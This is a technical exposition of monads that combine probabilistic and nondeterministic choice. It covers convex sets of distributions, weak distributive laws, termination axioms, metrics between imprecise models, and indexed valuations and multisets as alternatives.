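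Bonchi and colleagues gave a second proof in 2020, which doubles as a procedure for simplifying expressions. Take their example

```
(x +_½ y) ⊕ (x +_⅔ (x ⊕ y))
```

The first step uses distributivity to move every ⊕ to the outside. This always terminates, and here, after x +_⅔ x is simplified to x, it gives (x +_½ y) ⊕ x ⊕ (x +_⅔ y). The second step deletes every option that is a mixture of the others. The option x +_⅔ y is a mixture of x +_½ y with weight ⅔ and x with weight ⅓, since ⅔·½ + ⅓ = ⅔. The convexity law therefore removes it and leaves x ⊕ (x +_½ y), the segment on which x has a probability between ½ and 1.

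The procedure decides whether two expressions are equal only if the surviving options don't depend on the route taken. The theorem on unique bases guarantees this. A base of a convex set is a finite list of generators none of which is a mixture of the others. Suppose d₁, …, dₙ and e₁, …, eₘ are both bases of the same set. Then d₁ is a mixture of the e's, and each e is a mixture of the d's. Substituting the second kind of mixture into the first gives

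```
d₁ = α·d₁ + (1−α)·r
```

where r is a mixture of d₂, …, dₙ. If α were less than 1, d₁ would equal r, which the definition of a base rules out. So α = 1, and every e that contributes to d₁ must itself be equal to d₁. This puts d₁ in the second base. The same argument works for every other member of either base, so the two lists are the same apart from their order.

The paper also derives uniqueness from the Krein–Milman theorem of functional analysis, which shows that the base consists of the set's extreme points. These are the members that do not lie strictly between two others. In the robot's hexagon, they are the six corners.

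Software can thus store a convex set as a list of corners, but it has to prune the list repeatedly. Suppose the corners are x +_½ y, x +_½ z and z, and an observer cannot tell x from y. If we rename x and y to a, and z to b, the three points become a, a +_½ b and b, and the middle one is no longer a corner. Sequencing two steps also produces many candidate corners. If a corner of the first set gives positive probability to m states, and the second step has k corners for each of those states, that one corner produces kᵐ candidates.

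### A program equivalence

Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues (2020), in *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism*, illustrate proof by equations with a short program. It tosses a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability p, then chooses "true" or "false" nondeterministically, and returns whether the choice equals the coin. The program is equivalent to one with no coin at all:

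```
  (true ⊕ false) +_p (false ⊕ true)      the two results of the toss
= (true ⊕ false) +_p (true ⊕ false)      x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x
= true ⊕ false                           x +_p x = x
```

The proof does not mention schedulers or convex sets, and it covers every p at once. In practical terms, a random bit offers no protection against an opponent who sees it before acting. (If the nondeterministic choice comes first and the coin is fair, the program returns "true" with probability exactly ½, so the order of independent steps matters in C.)

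Equational proofs are only as good as the axioms, and for this combination it is easy to assume too much. In 2011, Gibbons and Hinze proposed a set of axioms for programs with both kinds of choice, which later work found to be faulty. Besides distributivity, the axioms included the rule that a program may toss a coin either before or after running a command m, if the toss only determines how to continue afterwards. Suppose m chooses nondeterministically between two values. After the first value both continuations give x, and after the second they give y and z. The rule then becomes

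```
x ⊕ (y +_p z) = (x ⊕ y) +_p (x ⊕ z)
```

This is distributivity the other way round, of ⊕ over +_p. On the left, y and z always occur in the ratio p to 1 − p. On the right, a scheduler can respond to the toss by picking y in the first case and x in the second, so that z never occurs. According to Affeldt and colleagues, Keimel and Plotkin showed that in an algebra with this equation, +_p is the same operation for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The examples in the 2011 paper did not depend on the mistake.

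To rule out errors of this kind, Affeldt and colleagues constructed a version of the convex-set monad in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They believe it is the first formalisation of a monad that combines both kinds of choice and keeps x +_p x = x. The construction confirms that the axioms have a model in which different probabilities remain different. They then used it for a complete machine-checked treatment of the Monty Hall problem, in which a host hides a prize behind one of three doors.

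For more complicated languages, even the correct distributivity equation can be hard to prove. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) considers programs that run in parallel and pass functions to one another. It derives the laws for each kind of choice on its own, but only one direction of the distributivity equation. The other direction may need prophecy variables, which let a proof refer in advance to the results of later steps.

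### Distributivity as an equation and as a law between monads

In a ring, multiplication distributes over addition, and Varacca and Winskel cite this as the leading example of an equation that does correspond to a distributive law of monads. The equation allows any expression to be multiplied out into a sum of products, and it doesn't make different sums of products equal. The ring monad is therefore an exact composite of two layers, with sums on the outside and products on the inside.

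Multiplying out also works for ⊕ and +_p, but the convexity law then merges any two sets of distributions that have the same mixtures. Beck's construction never merges anything, and nLab's *convex powerset of distributions monad* gives this merging as the reason why the distributivity axiom is not a distributive law of monads.

Varacca and Winskel make the same point using another part of Beck's theorem. A distributive law would give a version of P that acts on algebras with an operation +_p and still produces ordinary finite subsets. The convex sets in C are usually infinite, so C cannot come from such a law. It comes instead from a weak distributive law, which drops one of the unit equations.

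C still contains faithful copies of both original monads. A distribution d becomes the one-member set {d}, and a finite set of outcomes becomes the set of all distributions on those outcomes. A modeller can therefore move a model with only one kind of uncertainty into C without losing anything.

### Infinitely many options

A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions. Every set in C(X) is a credal set, but some credal sets are not finitely generated. With two outcomes, each non-empty credal set is an interval and has at most two extreme points. With three outcomes, a disc inside the triangle of distributions is a credal set, but every point on its edge is an extreme point, so no finite set of distributions generates it.

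A program that can choose from infinitely many options may also produce a set that is not closed. Suppose the program picks a whole number n ≥ 1 and then flips a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − 1/n. The mixtures of these options include every probability of heads from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so there is a least upper bound but no greatest probability. The Coq construction by Affeldt and colleagues handles such infinite choices by using all non-empty convex sets, with an operation that combines infinitely many options at once.

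### Stopping and the empty set

Programs can also fail, stop early or run out of permitted actions, and we write ★ for any such ending. The simplest approach treats ★ as one more outcome, with no new equations. An element is then a convex set of subdistributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of ★. Gürtler and Kaminski interpret expressions in their language as convex sets of subdistributions.

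Other approaches add equations for ★, and these determine which bounds are preserved. The bottom axiom, x ⊕ ★ = x, removes the option of stopping if there is an alternative. The top axiom, x ⊕ ★ = ★, equates a program that might stop with one that does. The black-hole axiom, x +_p ★ = ★, turns any positive chance of stopping into certainty. The table applies these axioms to two small programs, where "ok" marks a successful ending.

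| Equations added for ★ | Value of ok +_½ ★ | Value of ok ⊕ ★ | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | [½, ½] | [0, 1] | smallest and greatest probability of success |
| bottom | ½ | 1 | greatest probability only |
| top | ½ | 0 | smallest probability only |
| bottom and black hole | ★ | ok | whether success can be certain |

Without extra equations, the value of a program is an interval [a, b], and ★ is [0, 0]. The second row loses the lower bound because the bottom axiom gives [a, b] = [a, b] ⊕ [0, 0] = [0, b]. Engineers can use this theory to show that an accident is unlikely, if "ok" stands for the accident, but not to show that a program usually succeeds.

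In the fourth row, the empty set is added to C. Averaging requires one member from each set, so U +_p V is empty whenever V is, even if p is 0.99. The empty set therefore obeys the black-hole axiom. It also obeys the bottom axiom, because adding no options to U leaves U unchanged. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020) prove in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* that the equations of convex semilattices with these two axioms present the monad of possibly empty convex sets. Discarding every subdistribution with a positive probability of ★ turns a convex set of subdistributions into one of these sets.

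This theory suits a model in which ★ means that no action is available and the scheduler must make all its choices before any random event occurs. It poorly describes a machine that breaks down one time in a hundred. For such cases, Mio and colleagues keep only the bottom axiom. If one of the corresponding sets contains a subdistribution, it also contains every subdistribution that gives each outcome the same or a smaller probability.

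Bonchi and colleagues show that the axiom x +_p ★ = x, which looks like a natural counterpart to the bottom axiom, destroys all information about probabilities. By associativity, (x +_q ★) +_p y equals x +_{pq} (★ +_r y) for a suitable r. Applying the axiom to both expressions gives x +_p y = x +_{pq} y. Exchanging p and q gives x +_q y = x +_{pq} y, so x +_p y = x +_q y for all p and q.

### Distances between imprecise models

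Two models of the same system rarely agree exactly, because their probabilities are estimates, so it is more useful to measure how far apart they are. Suppose each pair of outcomes has a distance between 0 and 1. The Kantorovich distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability, where moving an amount w over a distance s takes w·s work. If neighbouring positions of the robot are ½ apart, turning (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0.3, 0.7, 0) means moving 0.2 over a distance of ½, so the Kantorovich distance is 0.1.

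The Hausdorff distance extends this to sets. It is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, one model gives the robot's first move a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.7, and another fixes the chance at 0.6. The first model's set is a segment, and its endpoints are the members furthest from (0.4, 0.6, 0), the second model's only distribution. Each endpoint is 0.05 away, so the two models are 0.05 apart.

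Mio and Vignudelli prove that C remains a monad when its sets carry this combined distance. The main difficulty is to show that flattening never moves two sets further apart. They also give a complete set of axioms. A quantitative equation s =_ε t means that s and t are at most ε apart. The seven equations of convex semilattices hold with ε = 0, and there are two new rules:

```
if x₁ =_ε y₁ and x₂ =_δ y₂, then
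     x₁ ⊕ x₂   =_{max(ε, δ)}      y₁ ⊕ y₂
     x₁ +_p x₂ =_{pε + (1−p)δ}    y₁ +_p y₂
```

An analyst can use these rules to estimate the effect of an error in one component. Suppose two models of a component are 0.2 apart, and the rest of the system is the same in both. If the component runs with probability 10%, the complete models are at most 0.02 apart. If a scheduler decides whether it runs, the bound stays at 0.2, because the scheduler may always choose to run it. *Compact Quantitative Equational Theories as Monad Restrictions* (2026) assigns a monad to every quantitative theory. It treats the purely probabilistic case as an example, in which the theory of +_p yields distributions with the Kantorovich distance.

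Mio and colleagues found that the black-hole axiom is incompatible with these distances. No two points are more than 1 apart, so x =_1 ★. The rule for +_p then implies that x +_p ★ is within 1 − p of x +_p x, which equals x. The black-hole axiom makes x +_p ★ equal to ★, so x is within 1 − p of ★. Since p can be arbitrarily close to 1, the distance is 0, so every x equals ★ and the theory describes only a single point.

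The black-hole axiom makes behaviour discontinuous. A program that stops with probability 0.001 is very close to one that never stops, but the axiom reduces the first to ★ and leaves the second unchanged. The bottom axiom does not cause this discontinuity, and Mio and colleagues show that with the bottom axiom alone, the quantitative theory is non-trivial and presents the metric version of the corresponding monad.

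## Weak distributive laws: dropping one unit equation

Plotkin's proof relies on both of Beck's unit equations, so a uniform swap from DP to PD is possible only if one of them is dropped. A weak distributive law is a natural map λ: DP ⇒ PD that satisfies both multiplication equations and the unit equation for P. It need not satisfy the unit equation for D, which requires λ to leave a set unchanged when that set has probability 1. Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice*, credits Gabriella Böhm with first studying such weakenings and Richard Garner with observing that this one suits monads of choice. In 2020 Alexandre Goy and Daniela Petrişan used it to combine D with the full powerset monad. Here P is that monad, so sets may be infinite or empty.

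Dropping the unit equation for P instead would be a mistake, because the other three equations allow a natural map that discards the probabilities. This map takes a distribution over sets and returns the set of all outcomes in those sets, each with probability 1. It turns {x} +_½ {y}, which involves no nondeterministic choice, into {x, y}, so a fair coin becomes an unknown choice.

### The law for sets and distributions

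Write p₁·A₁ + … + pₙ·Aₙ for the distribution that gives the set Aᵢ probability pᵢ. Goy and Petrişan's law is

```
λ(p₁·A₁ + … + pₙ·Aₙ) = { p₁·d₁ + … + pₙ·dₙ : each dᵢ is a distribution on Aᵢ }
```

The weak distributive law picks a distribution on each set, so the choice may be random. The obvious candidate, which picks one member from each set, is not a natural transformation.

Take Ξ = {a, b} +_½ {c, d} again. A distribution on {a, b} has the form a +_s b, and one on {c, d} has the form c +_t d. Averaging them gives

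```
a: s/2     b: (1−s)/2     c: t/2     d: (1−t)/2
```

As s and t vary from 0 to 1, these distributions fill a square. Its corners are a +_½ c, a +_½ d, b +_½ c and b +_½ d, the four mixtures that the obvious candidate produces.

Filling in the square restores naturality. If we rename c as a and d as b, the distributions in the square give a the probability (s + t)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If we rename first, Ξ becomes the set {a, b} with probability 1, and λ sends this to the set of all distributions on a and b, so the two results now agree. If we instead rename b as a and d as c, the square collapses to the single point a +_½ c, as the unit equation for P requires.

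The dropped equation fails when the set {a, b} is certain. The equation requires λ to return a set of two distributions, one where a is certain and one where b is certain, but λ returns a +_p b for every p from 0 to 1. The equation also fails for every other set with at least two members.

### From the law to convex sets

With a weak distributive law, Beck's construction of a composite monad gives PD an associative flattening rule that violates one of the two unit laws.

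Let S be any set of distributions. We add a trivial layer of certainty on the outside and flatten:

1. The unit of D turns S into the distribution over sets in which S is certain.
2. The law λ turns this into the set of all distributions over members of S.
3. The multiplication of D flattens each of these into a mixture of members of S.

The result is the convex closure of S, which equals S only if S is convex. Adding the trivial layer on the inside instead leaves S unchanged, because that unit law depends on the unit equation for P. Under a full distributive law, the three steps would also return S.

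Applying the combined map e twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the convex closure of a convex set is the set itself. Such a map is called idempotent. Splitting an idempotent means factoring it into two maps, one onto the elements it leaves unchanged and one that includes them back in the original collection. Here the first map sends a set of distributions to its convex closure, and the second includes the convex sets among all sets of distributions. The convex sets form a monad because the unit law that fails in general holds for all of them.

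Flattening stays within the convex sets only if certain unions are convex, and unions of convex sets usually aren't. With two outcomes, for example, the intervals [0, 0.2] and [0.6, 1] leave a gap between them. In *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws*, Bonchi and Santamaria (2021) prove that the union is convex when the family of sets is itself convex. A convex family that contains these two intervals also contains their weighted averages, such as [0.3, 0.6], so its union covers everything from 0 to 1.

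The law also generates the equations of the combined theory. In an algebra for the new monad, two ways of evaluating a distribution over sets of elements must agree, and this condition gives both convexity and distributivity. The first way combines the members of each set with ⊕ and then averages the results. The second applies λ, averages within each resulting distribution, and then combines all the averages with ⊕. When the distribution assigns probability 1 to {x, y}, the first way gives x ⊕ y and the second combines every mixture of x and y, so equating them gives the convexity law. For {x} +_p {y, z}, equating them gives the distributivity of +_p over ⊕.

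This monad contains all convex sets of distributions, including the empty set and sets with infinitely many corners. The convex-set monad C is the part containing only the non-empty, finitely generated sets. The more direct approach of using finite subsets from the start does not work with λ, because λ sends the set {a, b}, taken with probability 1, to infinitely many distributions. Listing only the corners does not help, because a corner can stop being a corner when outcomes are renamed. Bonchi and Santamaria, who work with weights that need not add up to 1, left open whether any weak law exists for finite subsets.

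### Couplings and relations

The proof that the law is unique uses an equivalent description of it. Let Φ be a distribution over sets. A distribution d belongs to λ(Φ) exactly when there is a joint distribution on pairs (A, x), with x a member of A, in which A is distributed as Φ and x is distributed as d. Such a joint distribution is called a coupling of Φ and d.

For example, let Φ be {a, b} +_½ {b, c}, and let d give a, b and c the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. This table is a coupling, so d belongs to λ(Φ):

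| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.5 |
| {b, c} | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each row describes how to choose from one set. From {a, b} we pick a with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and b with probability 0.6, and from {b, c} we pick b with probability 0.4 and c with probability 0.6.

We can also make both picks in advance. Tossing the two biased coins independently gives four plans:

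| Pick from {a, b} | Pick from {b, c} | Probability of the plan | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0.16 | a +_½ b |
| a | c | 0.24 | a +_½ c |
| b | b | 0.24 | b |
| b | c | 0.36 | b +_½ c |

Averaging the last column with these weights gives back 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Bonchi and Santamaria prove in general that the couplings produce exactly the convex closure of the deterministic picks. A scheduler that tosses a fresh coin in each set therefore gains nothing over one that tosses coins once at the start to select a complete plan.

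Couplings also extend D from functions to relations. A nondeterministic step from X to Y is a relation that links each state in X to the states that may follow it. The extended relation links a distribution μ on X to a distribution ν on Y if some coupling of μ and ν puts all its probability on linked pairs. Suppose a robot is at position 0 or 1 with equal probability and then either stays or advances by one. A coupling may move any part of the probability at 1 to position 2, but none of the probability at 0, so the robot ends at position 2 with probability between 0 and ½.

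Applying this construction to the relation "A contains x" gives λ. Conversely, every map DP ⇒ PD that satisfies the two equations for P comes from exactly one extension of D to relations that agrees with D on functions and preserves composition.

The coupling extension meets the composition requirement because D preserves weak pullbacks. This means that if two distributions, μ on X and ν on Y, become equal when we map X and Y to a common set Z, then they have a joint distribution on the pairs (x, y) that map to the same point of Z. We can construct it by drawing the point of Z first and then drawing x and y independently, given that point. "Weak" means that the joint distribution need not be unique. For example, two fair coins can be independent or always agree.

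The unit of D has no comparable property, and this is where the dropped equation fails. If we map a and b to a single point, a +_½ b becomes certain, although neither a nor b was. Arithmetically, 1 is a sum of two non-zero probabilities.

### Other kinds of weight

Bonchi and Santamaria replace probabilities with weights from a semiring, a number system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Their weighted sums give non-zero weight to finitely many outcomes, and the total weight need not be 1. They use earlier work by Clementino and colleagues to determine when the coupling construction gives a law. Whether it is a full law depends on whether 1 can be split into two non-zero parts:

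| Weights | A weighted sum is | Can 1 be split? | Law over P | Sets that survive the splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural numbers | a multiset | no | full | all sets |
| non-negative real numbers | a weighted list of outcomes | yes, ½ + ½ | weak | sets closed under mixtures |
| true and false | a finite subset | yes, "true or true" is true | weak | sets closed under unions of two members |

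The first row gives a full distributive law for multisets, which are unordered lists that allow repetition. If the set {a, b} occurs twice, the law picks an element separately for each copy and returns aa, ab and bb. The characterisation by convex closure fails here, because picking one element for both copies gives only aa and bb, and averaging these with whole-number weights cannot produce ab. Calculating the plans in the coupling example also required dividing by 0.5. Bonchi and Santamaria therefore prove the characterisation for positive semifields, where every non-zero weight has a reciprocal and non-zero weights never add up to zero. The last two rows use such semifields.

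The third row concerns two layers of nondeterminism. Bonchi and Santamaria note that an earlier paper wrongly described the rule "pick one member from each set" as a full distributive law of P over finite subsets. It is not one, because the rule is not natural. Closing its results under unions repairs it, just as convex closure repairs the rule for D.

The treatment of the empty set also follows from the coupling formula. If Φ gives the empty set any positive weight, there is no coupling, because the empty set has no member to receive that weight. λ(Φ) is then empty. For probabilities, this is again the black-hole axiom.

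Bart Jacobs constructed nearly the same monad in 2008 but excluded the empty set. It caused a problem because giving a set weight 0 should produce the zero sum, but multiplying every member of the empty set by 0 gives the empty set. The coupling formula needs no special convention for this case, because a set with weight 0 does not occur in Φ, so the result is the zero sum whether or not the set is empty.

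Admitting the empty set helps in modelling systems that run in loops, because the empty set is the least element in the order by inclusion. Bonchi and Santamaria also show that sequencing respects limits of increasing approximations. With these two properties, a standard framework can define a system's traces, the sequences of actions it can perform. Jacobs's version lacks the least element that this framework requires.

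### Only one possible law

Goncharov and colleagues show that the coupling law is the only option for the full powerset monad, so no alternative law avoids coin-tossing schedulers. Their theorem applies to any accessible construction F, meaning one with a fixed bound on how many elements of X any single member of F(X) uses. D is accessible because each of its distributions uses only finitely many outcomes. An accessible F has a natural map FP ⇒ PF that satisfies the two equations for P if and only if F preserves weak pullbacks, and that map is then unique.

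The proof works with extensions to relations. Researchers already knew that at most one extension is monotone, meaning that adding links to a relation never removes links from its extension. The remaining step was to show that every extension of an accessible construction is monotone.

The decisive step links each outcome x to a red copy and a blue copy of itself. Goncharov and colleagues show that an extension is monotone if it always links a distribution μ to the copy of μ in which everything is red. To prove that this condition holds for D, we first link each outcome to infinitely many uncoloured copies. The extension links μ to some distribution ν on these copies, and ν turns back into μ if we forget which copy is which. Since ν uses only finitely many copies, every outcome has some left over. We paint the copies that ν uses red, and paint the others so that each outcome has copies of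 both colours. Each outcome is now linked to a red copy and a blue copy, and ν has become the all-red copy of μ.

The full powerset construction has no such spare copies, because a set can contain every copy of an outcome. Uniqueness fails here, and Goncharov and colleagues find exactly three maps PP ⇒ PP that satisfy the two equations for the outer P. Take the set {{0, 1}, {2}}. The analogue of the coupling law sends it to {{0, 2}, {1, 2}, {0, 1, 2}}, the sets that contain at least one element from each member and nothing else. The other two maps merge the members and return only {{0, 1, 2}}, but they treat the empty set differently. None of the three is a full distributive law, since P has no such law with itself.

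For D, the theorem gives a second proof that no full law exists over the full powerset monad. A full law would satisfy the two equations for P, so it would have to be the coupling law, which fails the unit equation for D. Unlike Plotkin's argument, the theorem also implies that dropping both equations for D would still leave only the coupling law. Anyone who keeps naturality and the two equations for P can therefore avoid convexity only by changing D or P.

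### Continuous spaces

Distributions with finitely many outcomes cannot describe a robot whose position varies continuously. Goubault-Larrecq replaces them with continuous valuations, which assign probabilities to the open sets of a topological space and are closely related to ordinary probability measures. Hyperspaces, whose points are sets of outcomes, replace P. In the basic version these sets are compact, so the smallest expected value of a continuous quantity is always attained.

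For a random compact set with distribution μ, the law returns every valuation ν with

```
ν(U) ≥ μ(the random set lies entirely inside U)     for every open set U
```

If the random set lies inside U, any choice from it does too, so the probability of U must be at least the probability that the random set lies inside U. On Ξ, the condition requires {a, b} and {c, d} to have probability at least ½ each, hence exactly ½, which gives the square again. For a continuous example, suppose the robot's position is somewhere in [0, 0.2] with probability ½ and is 1 otherwise. The law allows every distribution that puts probability ½ on [0, 0.2] and ½ on 1, so the expected position lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

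Goubault-Larrecq proves weak laws for three versions of nondeterminism, which need increasingly well-behaved spaces:

| Nondeterminism | Who chooses | Spaces covered | What the composite monad records |
|---|---|---|---|
| demonic | an opponent | all topological spaces | smallest expected values |
| angelic | an ally | locally compact spaces, among others | largest expected values |
| erratic | neither | stably compact spaces, among others | both |

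In the demonic case, the idempotent again splits, this time through a list of expected values. One map takes a set of valuations to the smallest expected value of every suitable quantity. The other returns all valuations whose expected values are at least those minima. Applying the first map and then the second gives the convex closure of the set, together with any valuations that assign every open set at least as much probability as some member of the closure. For probability valuations on a compact Hausdorff space, such as a closed interval, this adds nothing beyond the convex closure.

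Goubault-Larrecq had already introduced the resulting monads in 2007, as monads of functionals called previsions. Reaching the same monads by a general method is still good evidence for the method. Goubault-Larrecq concludes that Garner had found "a, perhaps the, right way of combining monads".

In the case closest to ordinary probability theory, Radon probability measures on compact Hausdorff spaces model chance, and non-empty compact subsets model choice. Goy's 2021 thesis suggested that a weak distributive law should exist here, and Goubault-Larrecq confirms it. Given finitely many finite sets with assigned probabilities, the law returns the convex closure of the distributions obtained by picking one element from each set, as Goy and Petrişan's law does.

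Whether Goubault-Larrecq's law is monotone in this case was unsettled in 2024. Goubault-Larrecq reports that Quentin Aristote had earlier and independently obtained weak laws on stably compact spaces, but had also found that no monotone law exists on compact Hausdorff spaces. If neither made a mistake, Goubault-Larrecq's law cannot be monotone. But the formula for finite sets suggests that it is, because enlarging a set adds possible picks and removes none, so the convex closure can only grow. Every random compact set is a limit of random finite ones, and the law is continuous, so the same should hold for all random compact sets.

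## Keeping separate histories apart: indexed valuations and random multisets

With convex sets, a scheduler compensates for lost memory by randomizing its choices. Varacca and Winskel also developed a fix that preserves the memory by replacing D with a construction that never combines equal outcomes, so x +_p x no longer equals x.

An indexed valuation on X is a finite, unordered list of entries, each with an outcome and a weight. The same outcome may appear in several entries. Formally, it consists of a set of indices, a function that gives each index an outcome, and another that gives it a weight. Renaming the indices or adding entries of weight 0 does not change the indexed valuation. Varacca and Winskel suggest reading an index as a computation and its outcome as what an observer sees of that computation.

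Take the robot that advances with probability 0.6 on each attempt. After two moves from position 0, the two descriptions are

```
distribution:        0: 0.16    1: 0.48               2: 0.36
indexed valuation:   0: 0.16    1: 0.24    1: 0.24    2: 0.36
```

The indexed valuation has one entry for "advance, then fail" and another for "fail, then advance". Adding the weights of equal outcomes recovers the distribution.

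The operation U +_p V multiplies the weights in U by p and those in V by 1 − p, then joins the lists. Skew commutativity and associativity still hold, but x +_½ x has two entries of weight ½, whereas x has one entry of weight 1. Varacca and Winskel state their axioms using addition and scaling of weights instead of +_p, and they delete the axiom (p + q)x = px + qx, which gives x +_p x = x when q = 1 − p. Flattening multiplies each inner weight by the outer one and joins the lists, again without merging entries.

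### One choice for each history

Indexed valuations have a full distributive law over finite non-empty subsets. Write [S₁: p₁, …, Sₙ: pₙ] for a list of sets with their weights. The law is

```
d([S₁: p₁, …, Sₙ: pₙ]) = { [h(1): p₁, …, h(n): pₙ] : h(i) is in Sᵢ for each i }
```

The choice function h picks a member of the set at each entry, so if the same set occupies two entries, h may pick a different member for each.

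This is the obvious rule that failed for D, and it now respects renaming. Applied to [{a, b}: ½, {c, d}: ½], it returns four lists. If we then rename c as a and d as b, two of them coincide, which leaves

```
[a: ½, a: ½]     [a: ½, b: ½]     [b: ½, b: ½]
```

If we rename first, the list of sets becomes [{a, b}: ½, {a, b}: ½]. It still has two entries, and picking an element separately for each entry gives the same three lists. Plotkin's argument does not apply here because the unit equation covers only lists with a single entry, so the renamed object would have to be the set {a, b} with weight 1.

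In the program c1; c2; c3, the coin toss c1 gives [0: ½, 1: ½], and c2 turns this into [0: ½, 0: ½]. From each entry, c3 may set X to 0 or 1, so the possible results are [0: ½, 0: ½], [0: ½, 1: ½] and [1: ½, 1: ½]. Combining c2 and c3 first gives the same three lists, so [0: ½, 1: ½], which plain sets of distributions lost under one bracketing, appears under both. The scheduler cannot randomize, but it can set X to the outcome of the toss or to its opposite. With a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.3, X could therefore end at 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, as well as 0 or 1.

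One drawback of this repair is that c1; c2 and c2 now have different meanings, although both always leave X at 0. A compiler therefore cannot delete a coin toss just because the program overwrites the result. This restriction is correct for deterministic schedulers, since without the toss, the probability that X = 1 after c2; c3 can only be 0 or 1.

The lists also grow quickly. Suppose a program tosses ten fair coins, overwrites every result with 0, and then runs c3. There are 1,024 entries of equal weight before c3 and 1,025 possible lists after it, one for each number of entries that c3 sets to 1. The convex-set monad stores only the two endpoints of an interval. Across the 1,025 lists, the probability of getting 1 takes every multiple of 1/1,024 from 0 to 1, so with enough discarded coin tosses a deterministic scheduler can get close to any probability that a randomising one can produce.

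### What each model assumes about the scheduler

Varacca and Winskel prove an adequacy theorem for each of their two semantics. Adequacy means that the meaning computed from a program's parts agrees with the program's actual runs.

- An indexed valuation belongs to the meaning of a program exactly when some deterministic scheduler produces it. The list has one entry for each complete run, with the run's final state and its probability.
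- A distribution belongs to the convex-set meaning exactly when some randomising scheduler produces it, after we add up the probabilities of all runs that end in the same state.

Schedulers of both kinds may depend on the whole history. Sequencing is the only hard case in either proof. A deterministic scheduler for c; c′ consists of a scheduler for c and, for each complete run of c, a scheduler for c′. A choice function provides these schedulers for c′, because each run of c has its own entry. The convex-set semantics has only one continuation for each state that c can reach. The proof turns these continuations into a scheduler that treats all runs reaching the same state alike and randomizes where necessary.

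A modeller therefore has to ask whether whatever makes the unknown choices has a source of randomness outside the model. A controller with unknown but fixed code, which reacts only to a log of events, has none, so indexed valuations describe it exactly. An opponent can toss coins in private, and a physical environment usually has noise that the model leaves out, so convex sets suit both. The two models give the same worst-case bounds, but they can differ on whether an implementation meets a two-sided requirement, such as "X is 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6". If the implementer may use only the program's own randomness, c1; c2; c3 can meet this requirement and c2; c3 cannot, although convex sets make both look feasible.

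*A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs* (2018) builds on indexed valuations to verify programs that combine nondeterministic and probabilistic choice.

### Random collections

The other way to obtain a full distributive law is to change P and keep D. Let M(X) be the set of finite multisets on X, unordered collections that may contain an outcome more than once. The operation ⊕ now joins two multisets, so x ⊕ x contains two copies of x and no longer equals x.

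The law has type MD ⇒ DM and turns a multiset of distributions into a distribution over multisets. Jacobs (2021), in *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets*, reports that its existence had been folklore for some time, and gives four equivalent explicit definitions. Kozen and Silva (2023), in *Multisets and Distributions*, give the simplest description: the law puts the distributions in a list, samples each one independently, and discards the order of the results.

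In an example of Jacobs's, put in terms of coins, two coins come up heads with probability 1/3 and a third with probability 3/4. The law gives

| Resulting multiset | Probability |
|---|---|
| three heads | 1/12 |
| two heads, one tail | 13/36 |
| one head, two tails | 4/9 |
| three tails | 1/9 |

For instance, three heads have probability 1/3 · 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/12.

Kozen and Silva avoid most of the combinatorics by first proving the four equations for lists, where the law just multiplies probabilities. Forgetting the order of a list's elements before or after applying the law gives the same result, and every multiset comes from some list, so each equation that holds for lists also holds for multisets.

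Independent sampling broke the equation x ⊕ x = x for ordinary sets, but it causes no problem for multisets because they don't satisfy that equation anyway.

### Why a collection is not an unknown choice

The law for multisets is a distributive law, but it doesn't model unknown choice. In a multiset, x ⊕ y means "both x and y", whereas an unknown choice means "one of them, and nobody knows which". For example, if c3 produces both of its results in the program c1; c2; c3, the program returns the collection {0, 1} with probability 1, and nothing remains unknown.

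The three coins show the problem with treating such a collection as a list of options. Suppose somebody picks one of the coins, by an unknown rule, and tosses it. The probability of heads is between 1/3 and 3/4. In the distribution over multisets, however, all three coins have already landed, so whoever chooses a member of the multiset can see the results first. They are forced to choose heads only if all three coins show heads, which has probability 1/12, and they can choose heads unless all three show tails, which has probability 8/9. The resulting bounds of 1/12 and 8/9 are sound for somebody who picks a coin before the toss, but much looser than necessary.

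Multisets are the right model when a process actually returns many results. *Monads for Measurable Queries in Probabilistic Databases* (Dash and Staton, 2021) describes an uncertain database as a distribution over multisets of records. In its example, the database stores which actors appeared in which films and how much each film earned, and a query returns the actors in films that earned more than 200 million. Suppose two films certainly earned more than that, and an actor appeared in the first with probability 0.9 and, independently, in the second with probability 0.5. The answer lists the actor twice with probability 0.45, once with probability 0.5, and not at all with probability 0.05.

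Repetition matters when a query counts or adds values. If two films each took 100 million, the multiset of their takings sums to 200 million, but the set has only one element and sums to 100 million.

Point processes, which statisticians use for random scatterings of points such as trees or galaxies, have the same form. In *A Monad for Probabilistic Point Processes*, Dash and Staton (2021) compose two of them by sampling a collection of points, letting each point generate its own random collection, and joining the results. Expected counts compose too. If a forest has ten clusters on average, and each cluster has three trees on average wherever it lies, the forest has thirty trees on average. Dash and Staton note that point processes need not represent nondeterminism in the computational sense, and that probability theorists mostly treat them as random multisets.

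### One construction behind both repairs

Fujii, Montacute and Hasuo (2026), in *Monads and Distributive Laws in Substructural Contexts (Extended Version)*, show that indexed valuations and multisets come from the same construction. It starts with numbered slots, each containing an outcome. A weight on every slot describes chance, and marks on some of the slots describe a finite subset. The usual monads merge slots that contain the same outcome. The new construction only permits renumbering slots and adding or removing unused ones, so weighted slots become indexed valuations and marked slots become multisets.

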